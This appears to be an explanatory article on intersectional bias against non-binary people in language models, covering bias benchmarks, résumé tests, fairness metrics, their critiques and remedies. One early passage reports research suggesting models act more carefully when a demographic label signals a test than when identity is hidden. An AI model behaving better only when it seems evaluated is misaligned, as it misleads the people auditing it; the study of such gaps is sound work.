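Suppose a model originally chooses the better option in 40 dilemmas and the worse one in 60. When told that the person is non-binary, it changes 6 of the 60 in their favour (10%) and 2 of the 40 against them (5%), for a net bias of +5 points. Four changes in each direction would cancel out but still give a net bias of about −3 points, because the two rates have different denominators. Small values of net bias therefore call for some caution.

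The averages below cover 13 models. The researchers left out Command R7B, which gave no usable answer in 91.3% of cases with stated identities, though it almost always answered when the identities were in a puzzle. The prompts in the main test described a bad consequence of each option, and a second test left out the consequences.

| Average net bias (points) | Men | Women | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
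| Identity stated | +0.5 | +2.8 | +3.1 |
| Identity in a hard puzzle | −2.7 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Stated, without consequences | −2.8 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Hard puzzle, without consequences | −4.5 | −2.9 | −0.5 |

In the main test, non-binary people went from a small advantage to a small disadvantage when the model had to deduce their identity from a hard puzzle. Across all groups, the against rate rose by 4.4 points and the favour rate by only 0.9. Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance". In their view, models learn to respond carefully when a demographic label is present and respond less carefully without one.

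However, men and women lost about as much as non-binary people did. Non-binary people were 2.6 points ahead of men when identities were stated and 2.2 points ahead when puzzles were used. The test therefore gives little reason to think that hiding the label hurts non-binary people in particular. Results shifted against them in nine of the 13 models and in their favour in four. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 27% of the time.

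The puzzle also hides the label only partly, because the prompt includes "non-binary" in its list of possible genders and races. The model only has to work out whom the word applies to. A puzzle about race and gender may look even more like a test than a plain label does.

Another explanation is that hard puzzles change a model's decisions whatever the puzzles are about. The researchers checked this in six models with puzzles about favourite numbers and letters, using names to suggest each person's identity. In three small models, these puzzles reproduced 85% to 100% of the original shift, so solving a puzzle probably explains most of it. In DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, they reproduced only 19% and 33%.

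### What favourable treatment means

A positive net bias can reflect leniency towards people who behave badly, which isn't good treatment in the ordinary sense. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person described plays a bad role, like the bullying teacher. If a model reports the teacher when given no personal details about them, but stays silent when they are described as non-binary, it gets a positive score for favouring non-binary people.

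In the same experiment, Shafiei and colleagues also asked models whether each person could be the one described. When the prompt stated people's identities, the models output "yes" for 57.2% of men, 57.2% of non-binary people and 51.7% of women in bad roles. So non-binary people received more lenient decisions than men but were just as likely to be accepted as wrongdoers.

Even if a model really favoured non-binary people in its decisions, it could still harm them in other ways. For example, it could approve a non-binary person's visa and then call them "he" in the letter. Neither this experiment nor the one by Tamkin and colleagues would detect that error, because both measure only which option the model chooses.

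### Results for non-binary people of each race

The appendix to *Moral Safety in LLMs* gives net bias for all 15 combinations of gender and race. These are some of the results for non-binary people with stated identities:

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Muslim | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.9 | +2.6 | −4.2 | +3.4 | +10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +16.3 | +12.3 | +15.8 | +14.5 | +7.4 |
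| DeepSeek V3.2 | −2.8 | +2.5 | −9.9 | −3.5 | −11.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | +12.0 | +1.7 | +3.6 | +3.2 | −7.5 |

Claude's results look like compounding, since the model favoured white non-binary people by 10.2 points and disfavoured Hispanic non-binary people by 4.2. However, Gemini favoured all five groups and favoured white non-binary people least, while DeepSeek and Grok treated white non-binary people worse than the other four groups.

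Each model made 1,200 decisions about people with stated identities, an average of only 80 for each combination of identities. The appendix gives no margins of error for these combinations, but the published estimates for Claude's results by race imply a margin of roughly 13 points for a single combination and 18 points for the gap between two. The 14.4-point gap between white and Hispanic non-binary people could therefore easily be due to chance.

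The researchers also paired each dilemma with only three sets of four people, so no dilemma covered all 15 combinations. White and Hispanic non-binary people may have scored differently partly because the models judged them in different dilemmas.

Checking for compounding also requires the results for men. Claude's net bias was −4.0 for white men and −5.8 for Hispanic men, a gap of 1.8 points. The gap among non-binary people was 12.6 points larger than that. In the puzzle version, though, the gap was 8.5 points among non-binary people and 10.3 among men, so the apparent compounding disappeared.

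The same calculation for all 13 models gives an excess against Hispanic non-binary people in seven of them and the reverse in six. The average excess is 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about six points if you treat the models as independent. These results show no sign of consistent compounding, but they could have missed an effect of five points. The larger hiring and medical experiments can't settle the question either, because they did not report results for non-binary people by race.

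Changing the wording of the question can affect a model's measured bias more than changing the identity. On a subset of 20 dilemmas, Shafiei and colleagues reworded the instruction to assume that someone was the person described in three other ways. Gemma 2's net bias across all groups ranged from −29.7 to +13.4 points depending on the wording. A difference of a few points between two identities is therefore hard to interpret, because using a synonym in the instruction can shift the bias by about 40 points.

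### Combined tests without non-binary people

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one, a Black man and a white woman each approach the narrator, and the question is who was trying to buy drugs. Unless the text contains more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell.

Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave six models the BBQ questions that combine race with gender or with social class. The questions included only male and female genders. When the race and gender questions gave too little information to answer, five of the models correctly declined to choose at least 99% of the time, while Llama 3 did so only 24% of the time.

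This is good behaviour, but it leaves almost nothing to compare. One measure, a ratio between groups, becomes infinite if one group never gets a favourable answer and another gets just one. This happened with several models that made hardly any mistakes.

When questions gave enough information to answer them, the results depended on which identities the questions combined. On race and class, models did better when the right answer matched a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got 80% of those questions right, compared with 67% of the questions whose answers went against a stereotype. On race and gender, five of the six models did better when the right answer went against a stereotype. If these two combinations have opposite effects, neither is a good guide to how models handle questions that combine race with being non-binary.

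Boufaied and colleagues also repeated a sample of questions 20 times with the same prompts. On average, Llama 3 gave its most common answer in only 73% of the runs. A tester who asked such a model about each identity only once could mistake this randomness for discrimination.

*Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (Yanaka, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar benchmark, inter-JBBQ, which covers renting a home, finding a spouse, academic research and everyday manners in Japan. The comparisons the paper discusses in detail involve women, men and "transgender person", so they don't show how the models treat non-binary people as a separate group.

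In one example, combinations of personal details affected a model's answers unpredictably. A question asked whether a woman or a transgender person would be more successful in the marriage market, without giving enough information to choose. The largest version of the Japanese model Swallow with extra training to follow instructions correctly declined to answer. It chose the woman when both people came from the Philippines, but declined again when both also earned 10 million yen a year. The added details were identical for both people, so they should not have changed the answer.

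Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the effect of an identity depends on the context and on the person's other characteristics. They also acknowledge that they had too few questions about each combination for statistical analysis, so the Swallow example could reflect a real interaction or just an unstable answer.

*Invisible Influences*, by Arimanda and colleagues, varied the persona the model adopted instead of the person it was judging. The six personas included a gay teacher in a rural school and an elderly immigrant woman with a small business, but none was non-binary. The researchers describe their set of 260 test sentences as a proof of concept. Adding a non-binary persona would show how a model imagines that person talking, which may differ from how it would treat them as an applicant or a patient.

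### "They/them" on a résumé

Résumés are well suited to testing combined identities because a name can suggest a person's race and pronouns can suggest their gender. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested résumés with they/them pronouns. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. Their hiring decisions did not consistently favor either non-binary candidates or men over the other, but the models generally rated non-binary candidates as the best qualified of the three groups.

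The two results are hard to reconcile. Praising candidates without offering them the job would resemble the tokenism in the simulated conversations about disabled candidates, but the hiring results varied too much to establish that pattern. The researchers suggest that the models may not have fully captured the meaning of "they/them" on a résumé. Also, not everyone who lists those pronouns is non-binary.

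No résumé test seems to have reported results for they/them candidates of different races, or to have used neopronouns. The recent tests that vary race compare men with women:

- *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models. The oldest one mentioned in the results, GPT-3.5-turbo, was the only model to favour white candidates and the only one to significantly favour men. Ten of the others favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points.
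- *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared names associated with men, women and three racial groups against a résumé with no name. The effects differed between models and between résumés.
- *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) put a title and pronouns beside each name, as in "Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him)", and also varied details such as the opening adjective.

In the first of these tests, the models that most favoured women also tended to favour Black candidates most. The researchers think the same safety training may produce both preferences. If that training also teaches models to favour the label "non-binary", it could explain why non-binary people did well in the tests that stated identities. The training would then protect someone less if their résumé has no pronouns or the employer's form offers only "male" and "female".

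The nameless résumé in the second test showed that some models marked down both men's and women's names. Gemini, for example, gave an underqualified candidate a lower score with either kind of name than with none. A direct comparison of men's and women's names would not have shown this. A test of they/them pronouns likewise needs a version without pronouns, because a model might penalise anyone who lists pronouns, whichever ones they are.

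The third test's design is more realistic, but its results are harder to interpret. If a model prefers Daniel Hill to a woman with the same experience, the cause could be his name, his pronouns or the adjective in his summary. A basic test of compounding would need only four versions of a résumé, pairing a white or Black candidate's name with "he/him" or "they/them" and keeping everything else the same.

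### What labels and templates leave out

A test that describes someone as "a Hispanic non-binary person" measures how a model responds to that label. Loan applications rarely describe people this way, but in real documents a model may find clues to someone's identity in a name, a dialect, a volunteer job at a queer community centre or a medical history. The test may therefore miss how the model responds to people who never use the label.

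Shafiei and colleagues made their test more realistic by replacing the labels with names. For non-binary people, they chose names that people of any gender use, such as Riley, Amari, Guadalupe and Noor. Nine of the 14 models became less favourable to the people in the dilemmas overall, and five became more favourable. Gemini went from +11.4 to −17.5 points. We can't learn much about non-binary people from these results, because the averages cover every group and most people called Riley are men or women.

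Researchers can choose names that strongly suggest someone is a Black woman, but no first name reliably suggests that someone is non-binary. Pronouns are a clearer but imperfect sign. A phrase such as "my non-binary support group" would be clearer still, but it is nearly as explicit as labeling the person non-binary.

Templates with fixed answers also miss differences in how a model writes about people. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Desimone and Alonso Alemany, 2026) proposes having a model write many texts about the same situation while changing only the group. A program then groups phrases with the same main words, such as "faced obstacles" and "obstacles she had faced", and compares how often they occur. Each phrase's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the two sets of texts, so zero means that it is equally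 common in both. Experts read the passages containing the phrases with scores furthest from zero and judge whether they are harmful.

For example, "inspiring" can sound harmless in one text but become a problem if it regularly replaces "reliable" for one group. The method was tried on Spanish texts about disabled people. To use it to look for compounded harms, researchers would need texts about four groups, such as white men, Black men, white non-binary people and Black non-binary people.

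Simple templates are still useful despite these gaps. Yanaka and colleagues accept that their templates limit the variety of the text but point out that fixed wording allows a precise comparison between combinations of identities. If only the word "non-binary" changes, and the model's answer changes every time, the word caused the change. Names offer less certainty, because if a model treats "Jamal (they/them)" worse than "Connor (they/them)", the cause could be race, or the age or social class the model associates with each name.

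Shafiei and colleagues make a related argument for their puzzles. A model may interpret a dialect, a name and a label differently, and some of these cues suggest more strongly than others that it is being tested. With a puzzle, researchers can check whether the model inferred the right identity. Most of the models they tested identified both gender and race correctly more than 98% of the time, so misidentification can't explain the results.

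A template can show a developer, before anyone uses the product, that a model has learned to react to the words "Black" and "non-binary" together. Finding out whether a Black non-binary applicant is less likely to get an interview requires real résumés, which contain other clues about the applicant, and a record of what the employer did next. Tamkin and colleagues call studies of real applications the gold standard but note that they are expensive and raise privacy and ethical problems.

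## Is comparing subgroups the same as intersectionality?

No, but comparing subgroups is a useful part of intersectionality. Computer scientists usually test "intersectional fairness" by checking whether a system gives similar results for every combination of groups, such as Black women and white non-binary people. These tests find gaps that separate tests by race and gender miss, but a system can pass the best-known one no matter how badly it treats a very small group. Intersectionality is also about why the gaps exist and who has the power to change them, which AI researchers often leave out. Critics add that nobody can list every group that matters, and that equal results can still be unjust. Some queer people refuse to let software categorise them, although this makes unfair treatment of them harder to prove.

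### Subgroup fairness

A lender with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women among its applicants could approve every Black man and every white woman and reject everyone else. Testing by gender alone or race alone would show no gap, because the lender would approve half of each group, yet no Black woman could get a loan. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

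Gaps between subgroups can arise without anyone intending them. Kearns and colleagues found such gaps after applying standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises evidence that common methods of reducing bias often equalise results for each characteristic separately but leave large gaps between combinations of characteristics.

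Kearns and colleagues proposed a test called subgroup fairness. For every combination of protected characteristics, the tester calculates a score:

score = group's share of the population × difference between the group's approval rate and the overall rate

A system passes the test if no group's score is above a chosen threshold. "Approval" can mean any favourable decision. Another version compares error rates.

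The score depends on group size because estimates for tiny groups are unreliable. The test also covers only groups that the tester can define by characteristics such as race or disability. Otherwise, anyone could call an imperfect system unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong.

That still leaves many groups, since 20 yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a million combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can always find an unfairly treated group. But ordinary learning algorithms often can in practice, so the researchers used them to train fairer systems. One algorithm produces a decision rule, another searches for the group with the worst score, and the first then adjusts the rule.

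Weighting by size can hide serious harm to small groups. Suppose that Black non-binary refugees make up 2 in 10,000 of the people applying for a visa, a share of 0.0002. Approval rates can differ by at most 1 (everyone approved versus no one), so this group's weighted score can never exceed 0.0002. With a threshold of 0.01, the system would pass even if it rejected every one of them.

A stricter threshold would not be practical. If the overall approval rate were 50%, the threshold would have to be below 0.0001 to detect that the system rejected the whole group. The system would then also fail if a group that made up half of all applicants had an approval rate 0.02 percentage points from the average. Even with a million applicants, chance alone would usually produce a bigger gap.

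### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proposed a test that gives small groups the same protection as large ones. They started from the 80% rule, an American guideline under which it is evidence of discrimination if a disadvantaged group's success rate is less than 80% of an advantaged group's. Differential fairness applies a similar comparison to every pair of groups:

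e^(−ε) ≤ one group's rate / another group's rate ≤ e^ε

When ε (epsilon) is 0, all groups have the same rates, and a higher ε means more inequality. The 80% rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. The formula applies to rejections as well as approvals, so a company can't improve its score by choosing which of the two to report.

Foulds and colleagues compare the two tests with an example in which 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority get a favourable decision. The scores below follow from those rates:

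| Minority's share of the population | Subgroup fairness score | Differential fairness (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.175 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 0.063 | 2.08 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 2.08 |
| 0.02% | 0.0001 | 2.08 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the system fails the subgroup test when the minority is 10% of the population but passes when it is 1%. Its differential fairness score is equally poor in both cases.

Protecting the smallest groups also protects the larger ones that contain them. For example, the approval rate for all non-binary people is an average of the rates for Black, white and other non-binary people, so it must fall between the lowest and highest of those rates. But protecting a larger group doesn't necessarily protect the smaller groups within it. In 1994 US census data on income, one gender was nearly three times as likely as another to have a particular outcome (ε = 1.03). When people were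 grouped by gender, race and nationality combined, one group was about seven times as likely as another (ε = 1.98).

Training a system to meet this standard made it slightly less accurate. On the census data, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1% while ε fell from 1.65 to 0.43. None of these data sets had a non-binary category.

The larger problem is the amount of data required. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes differential fairness as protecting all groups regardless of size, but testers can calculate its ratios only if they have a reliable rate for each group. That requires a reasonable number of people in every combination of identities, whereas the estimates for subgroup fairness depend on the total amount of data.

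If a system rejects both members of a group of two, for example, their approval rate is zero and the ratio has no finite limit. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to each count. With a constant of 1, the group's estimated approval rate becomes 25%, which makes the worst possible treatment look much milder. They recommend the test for two or three characteristics, which usually produce 4 to 32 groups.

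### "Enough" instead of "equal"

That recommendation would rule out many of the combinations that matter to non-binary people. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate that an audit in Europe might need to cover 2,592 groups, based on three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders ("male", "female" and "neither"), nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. A third of these groups, 864, would consist of people who are neither male nor female.

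Himmelreich and colleagues object to subgroup fairness because it sets a lower standard for small groups, which often include the people a fairness test is meant to protect. It can also discourage companies from collecting data. Suppose a system is right about 15% of the people in one group and 85% of people overall, a difference of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which passes a threshold of 0.01. If the company collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The system now fails, although it treats the group as it did before.

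They suggest testing whether a system works well enough for each group, rather than equally well for all of them. The tester calculates a range for the system's accuracy:

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

Here m is the measured accuracy for a group and n is the number of people in it. An optimistic tester assumes the system is good enough and uses the top of the range, while a pessimistic tester assumes it isn't and uses the bottom.

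The hypothetical name recogniser got 70% of 20 Black non-binary people's names right. The optimist would accept that its accuracy for this group might be as high as 87%, while the pessimist would certify only 53%. If it had scored 70% with 1,000 people, the figures would be 72% and 68%. The pessimistic rule therefore gives a company with a good system a reason to recruit more test participants from small groups.

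However, this formula fails for very small groups. If the recogniser got two names out of two right, the margin would be zero, and even the pessimistic estimate of its accuracy would be 100%. Himmelreich and colleagues present their tests as illustrations rather than finished tools. A standard of "enough" also permits inequality. If the required accuracy is 80%, a system passes with 99% for white men and 80% for Black non-binary people.

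### The same score for different patterns

A fairness score measures how large a gap is, but not whether harms compound. Imagine two systems that make decisions about four groups of equal size:

| Group | Approved by system A | Approved by system B |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 40% |
| White non-binary people | 50% | 60% |
| Black men | 50% | 60% |
| Black non-binary people | 40% | 40% |

In system A, being Black and being non-binary each lower the approval rate by 10 points, and together they lower it by 20, so the effects add up but don't compound. In system B, each identity alone raises the rate by 20 points. Adding these effects would give Black non-binary people an approval rate of 80%, but their actual rate is 40%. Both systems nevertheless have the same subgroup fairness score (0.025) and the same ε (0.41).

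Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested intersectional fairness scores on artificial loan data in which they controlled how race and gender affected the decisions. The scores responded more strongly to separate effects of race and gender that added up than to an effect that came only from their combination.

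The difference also matters in law. Someone rejected by system A could make separate complaints of race and gender discrimination. In system B, Black and white people have the same overall approval rate, as do men and non-binary people, so neither complaint would succeed. The Black women who sued General Motors faced a similar problem. Kanubala and Valera call only the pattern in system B "intersectional", but Crenshaw's account is broader and also includes Black women who face race and sex discrimination side by side.

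### Six tenets and 30 papers

Even a perfect measure of compounding would leave out much of what intersectionality means to the people who developed it. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed 30 AI papers using six tenets from *Intersectionality*, a book by the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge:

| Tenet | What it means for AI research | Papers that engaged with it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Identities overlap, and people without power should help to produce knowledge about them. | 97% |
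| Social inequality | Inequality has social and historical causes and is not inevitable. | 83% |
| Social justice | Researchers should try to end an injustice as well as document it. | 83% |
| Relationality | Groups and social structures affect one another, and researchers are part of these relationships. | 60% |
| Social context | Researchers' conclusions depend on where, when and by whom the work is done. | 57% |
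| Power | Systems such as racism and sexism reinforce each other, and researchers hold power too. | 53% |

Most of the papers treated intersectionality as fairness between subgroups. Ovalle and colleagues found it suspicious that so many claimed to care about justice and inequality when barely half discussed power. Of the papers that blamed bias only on data or models, 30% discussed power.

The percentages are based on a lenient standard. For each tenet, the reviewers asked three or four questions about a paper and counted it as engaging with the tenet if the answer to any of them was yes. A paper could count as engaging with complexity just by considering combinations of social categories, which almost any paper on the subject would do, and as engaging with power just by mentioning the word. When the reviewers required at least three yes answers, engagement with relationality fell from 60%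 to 7%.

Their judgements are also open to disagreement. In one place they cite the differential fairness paper as mentioning power only in its abstract, and in another as discussing power and inequality in depth before turning to subgroups. A longer version of that paper does discuss these subjects, including poverty, mass incarceration and the bullying of transgender and non-binary students. Foulds and colleagues want equal outcomes because, they argue, apparent differences in "merit" between groups often result from such conditions.

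All the papers came from a single search for "intersectionality machine learning", so they may not represent AI fairness research as a whole. They included essays by critics of subgroup fairness, which probably raised the figure for power. Three people assessed 11 of the papers and agreed on 83% of the judgements on average, while some of the other 19 had only one assessor.

The review is most useful in showing what researchers lose when they leave out the social background. Several papers took their standard of fairness from discrimination law and cited Crenshaw, who had argued that this law overlooked Black women. Another paper estimated results for Black women partly from data on white women and Black men. Ovalle and colleagues don't reject such methods, but they want researchers to state the social assumptions behind them. Estimating results this way means assuming that the treatment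 of white women and Black men is a good guide to the treatment of Black women, which was untrue at General Motors.

### The 86 papers on queer people

The review by Weber and colleagues found a similar gap in research on queer people and language technology. Most of the 86 papers did not take an intersectional view or involve the people affected. Only 3 of the 15 papers on text classification, which includes hate speech filters, involved queer people. Most researchers used pronouns, lists of identity words or automatic scores instead of asking queer people. One exception was a workshop where non-binary and intersex people discussed how they wanted translations to represent them.

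The reviewers marked a paper as intersectional if it explicitly addressed intersectionality, and they also considered whether it discussed power and justice. One person read each paper, and a second checked 11 of them. Agreement was lower on intersectionality than on the involvement of queer people (0.62 compared with 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

They also left out papers that merely listed sexuality among many characteristics. This was reasonable for a review of queer research, but it probably excluded some large tests that compare many combinations of groups. The low number of intersectional papers therefore applies to research focused on queer people and does not show how often broader tests include them.

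### Which groups should count?

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that tests of equality between subgroups face a dilemma. Blog of the APA's *Unfairness in AI* (2022) sets out the same problem, which has four steps:

1. To compare groups, a tester needs a list of them.
2. If every combination belongs on the list, the tester has to keep dividing. Black women become working-class Black women, then queer working-class Black women, and so on, until each group contains one person.
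3. A single person has no group average, so there is nothing left to compare.
4. If the tester stops earlier, the choice of groups is arbitrary, and a system can pass while treating an omitted group badly. This is the gerrymandering that the test was supposed to prevent.

The same problem affects the category "non-binary". A tester could divide it into agender, bigender and genderfluid people, then divide each group by race and disability. Feminist philosophers have faced a version of this problem too. In the journal *Ergo*, Kong discusses the worry that "Black women" is just a smaller category that someone can divide again.

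Kearns and colleagues accept that no test can cover every conceivable group, so the dispute is about step 4. Testers have to limit which groups they test, but the choice need not be arbitrary. Someone testing translation software for asylum cases has good reason to include language and gender before handedness, because applicants depend on translation and officials look for inconsistencies. Intersectionality can help with this choice by directing attention to the systems of power in a particular setting.

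Leaving out an attribute can leave subgroups unprotected. Kearns and colleagues describe a Facebook policy, reported in 2017, that protected groups from hate speech if they were defined by a combination of listed attributes. The list included race, religion, gender identity and serious disability, so disabled non-binary people qualified. It did not include age or class, so elderly or poor non-binary people did not qualify as groups of their own.

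### When equal results are still unjust

Kong also argues that seeking equality between subgroups reflects a misunderstanding of both intersectionality and fairness. Intersectionality concerns oppression, such as racism and sexism, but a subgroup test compares people by attributes, such as race and gender. The test can show that Black women get worse results without showing why. An engineer who looks only at the results may therefore correct the difference without addressing its cause.

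Kong's example is a well-known study of commercial face analysis software, which had error rates of 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women and at most 0.3% for white men. An engineer might attribute this gap to a shortage of Black women in the training images. Kong suggests that the shortage arose because the people who collected the images may have thought of white people and men as typical humans, and because technology companies employed few Black women who might have noticed the problem. Adding images of Black women would reduce the errors, but it wouldn't change who makes the next data set.

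Another problem with this example is that the software in the study classified faces only as male or female. Even if it made no mistakes about the groups tested, men and women of any race, it would still erase non-binary people by giving every one of them a wrong answer.

A system can also treat subgroups equally by treating them all badly. Kearns and colleagues note that a system that gives everyone the same answer passes their test, so a visa system that rejected every applicant would pass. Developers would normally avoid such a system by also requiring accuracy. It's harder to fix a system whose purpose is the problem. Foulds and colleagues tested their method on data from COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. Equalising the scores would not change whom the police arrest, and Ovalle and colleagues object to this kind of prediction because it is a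 product of selective policing and punishment.

Kong therefore distinguishes a weak sense of fairness, which most AI research uses, from a strong one that covers more than the distribution of outcomes. Kong gives good reasons to think that equal outcomes are not sufficient for justice, but does not show that they are unnecessary. A Black non-binary applicant whom a résumé scanner rejects unfairly has a complaint about the scanner, even if changing it would leave racism and transphobia in place elsewhere.

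### Why measure the gaps at all?

It is also hard to challenge a disparity that nobody has measured. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, major technology companies pulled back their face recognition software after public criticism of its lower accuracy for Black women. The companies could have dismissed individual complaints as isolated errors, but measured error rates were harder to dismiss.

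In this case, a simple comparison of subgroups affected power, although power was not part of the test. Other people had to use the numbers to pressure the companies. They also had to decide what to ask for, because equal accuracy is not always an improvement. If the police use face recognition more often against Black people, software that recognises Black women better could expose them to more surveillance.

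Non-binary people have no error rates to cite if a company records gender only as "male" or "female".

### Refusing a category

Some people don't want a "non-binary" option, although adding one is the obvious remedy. Weber and colleagues describe critical refusal, the practice of opting out of being measured or labelled. Someone might leave the gender question on a form blank, write in deliberately ambiguous language, or use irony and coded speech to resist classification. Researchers can also refuse to use categories they think are harmful.

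The objection applies even to a form with 50 genders. To be included, a person still needs a stable identity that an institution can understand. Someone whose gender changes, or who considers it nobody else's business, may find this demand as unwelcome as being called "he". Some queer theorists conclude that data science is incompatible with queerness, while others want to rebuild the field around imperfect data that communities gather for themselves.

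It is unclear how many non-binary people refuse labels. Tens of thousands of Gender Census participants chose words to describe themselves, but people who dislike labels may be less likely to take a survey about them.

Refusing to state a gender can also hide harm. Suppose a company tests a speech recogniser on 100 Black non-binary people, and 40 of them don't state their gender, perhaps because software has treated them badly before. If the error rate is 10% for the other 60 and 30% for these 40, the company will report a rate of 10% for Black non-binary people, when the true rate is 18%.

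This is a reason to encourage people to take part, but not to force them or to guess their gender from their names or voices. A company can measure errors with volunteers who describe themselves for a study, without asking every customer for a label. People who decline would still be missing from the results, but they could report a harm in their own words.

The designer Fe Simeoni suggests replacing the boxes. Nightingale's *Datafying Mixed Social Identities* presents the Gender Diamond, a diagram with separate scales for femininity and masculinity. A woman who isn't non-binary would typically be high on femininity and low on masculinity, while an agender person would be low on both. People whose gender varies can mark several places. Simeoni sees the diagram as a complement to intersectionality, which combines categories such as race and gender, because it offers a way to question the categories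 within each one. A similar diagram could show how far someone feels both local and foreign.

This would describe many people better than a list of three genders, but a tester comparing error rates would still have to decide which parts of the diagram to group together, and could again hide a badly treated group inside a larger one. Someone who rejects femininity and masculinity as descriptions of their gender would also have nowhere to put a mark. Simeoni also acknowledges that minority groups don't always need or want data to represent them.

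## What could reduce compounded harms?

Researchers have reduced some of the errors behind compounded harms, but hardly any have tested a remedy on people with combined identities. One change to a small model's vocabulary made it much better at using "xe", and better prompts produced more gender-neutral translations. Training on human preferences, which companies use to make chatbots safer, sometimes increased bias against transgender and non-binary people. Affected people can help build data sets, ask for corrections or refuse to use a system, though this often takes up their time or reduces their privacy. EU law has begun to name intersectional discrimination, while a US executive order lists intersectionality among the ideas to keep out of language models that the government buys.

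### A general fix can help the worst-off most

A remedy can help people with a particular combination of identities without targeting that combination. In the invented example, the non-binary immigrant used a translation service 200 times a year and suffered 16 harms, while the non-binary native speaker suffered 0.4. Halving the service's error rate would spare the immigrant eight harms a year and the native speaker 0.2.

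Lowering the error rate helps the immigrant only if it improves the translations they use. If developers halved the error rate for translations out of English but left translations from Bengali unchanged, someone who mostly translates letters from Bengali would gain almost nothing. A bilingual reviewer could also halve the immigrant's harms, with no change to the software, by raising the share of errors caught from 20% to 60%.

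### Whole neopronouns and rewritten biographies

Splitting neopronouns into pieces makes them harder for a model to learn. In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle and colleagues added each form of "xe" to a model's vocabulary as a single token. They then trained the model further on Wikipedia biographies in which they had changed some of the pronouns to "xe". In one version they updated the whole model, and in another only the lists of numbers that represent words. With 10% of the pronouns changed, the smallest model chose the right pronoun this often:

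| Version of the model | "He" | "She" | "Xe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 71.6% | 0.7% |
| Further training, ordinary tokeniser | 89.6% | 86.1% | 14.5% |
| Further training, whole neopronouns | 94.8% | 83.5% | 37.8% |
| Whole neopronouns, only word representations updated | 85.0% | 72.2% | 53.6% |

The version that did best on "xe" lost about 12 points on "he". Ovalle and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because the version helped the worst-served group most, but they think the people affected should have a say in this trade-off.

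The best models of 2025 could already use a neopronoun when told to, so this fix probably matters most for small models, such as those that run on phones. The experiment compared pronouns in English, including only one neopronoun, and did not examine race or disability.

Rewriting pronouns also has a limit that more training wouldn't remove. If you change "he" to "xe" in a biography of a white American senator, a model can learn some grammar, but nothing about the life of a Black non-binary person. Weber and colleagues add that altered text doesn't represent how people write and is hard to adapt to languages other than English. Only two of the 86 papers they reviewed focused on reducing bias in language models, and they observe that developers rarely adopt such methods.

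### Neutral or visible in translation

Translators who want to avoid misgendering someone have two main options in a language like Italian. They can leave gender out by choosing neutral wording, such as *persone pensionate* ("pensioned people") instead of the masculine *pensionati*. They can also use a new word ending that is neither masculine nor feminine, so that *scienziato* or *scienziata* ("scientist") becomes *scienziatə*. These new endings make non-binary people visible, and some people use them to state openly who they are.

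*Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether four models could use such endings. GPT-4 did best. Given eight worked examples, it produced the right form for about 59% of the words that needed one, but it also added about 47 misplaced endings for every 100 such words. Another model, Mixtral, translated "remain silent" with the new ending on both the verb and the word for silence.

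Neutral wording avoids unfamiliar endings, but models don't produce it reliably either. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) gave five open models sentences from the European Parliament to translate from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Each model had to label a sentence as "gendered" or "neutral", then translate it accordingly. The models usually chose the right label, but they often wrote a gendered translation after choosing "neutral". An analysis of the strongest model, Qwen 2.5 72B, suggested that the label had little influence on whether the translation was gendered or neutral.

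Better instructions helped, especially with the larger models. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) also found that systems still defaulted to masculine translations but gave more varied and neutral ones when the prompt asked for alternatives. Relying on prompts puts the work on users, who have to know that the problem exists and how to ask for alternatives.

Software could do some of the checking. In *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) proposed using a language model to judge whether a translation is gender-neutral. When Savoldi and colleagues adapted the method, their best model, GPT-4o, correctly judged 92% of 1,000 translations. A translation service could use such a model to warn people who can't read the output that it isn't gender-neutral, although nobody seems to have tried this with immigrants.

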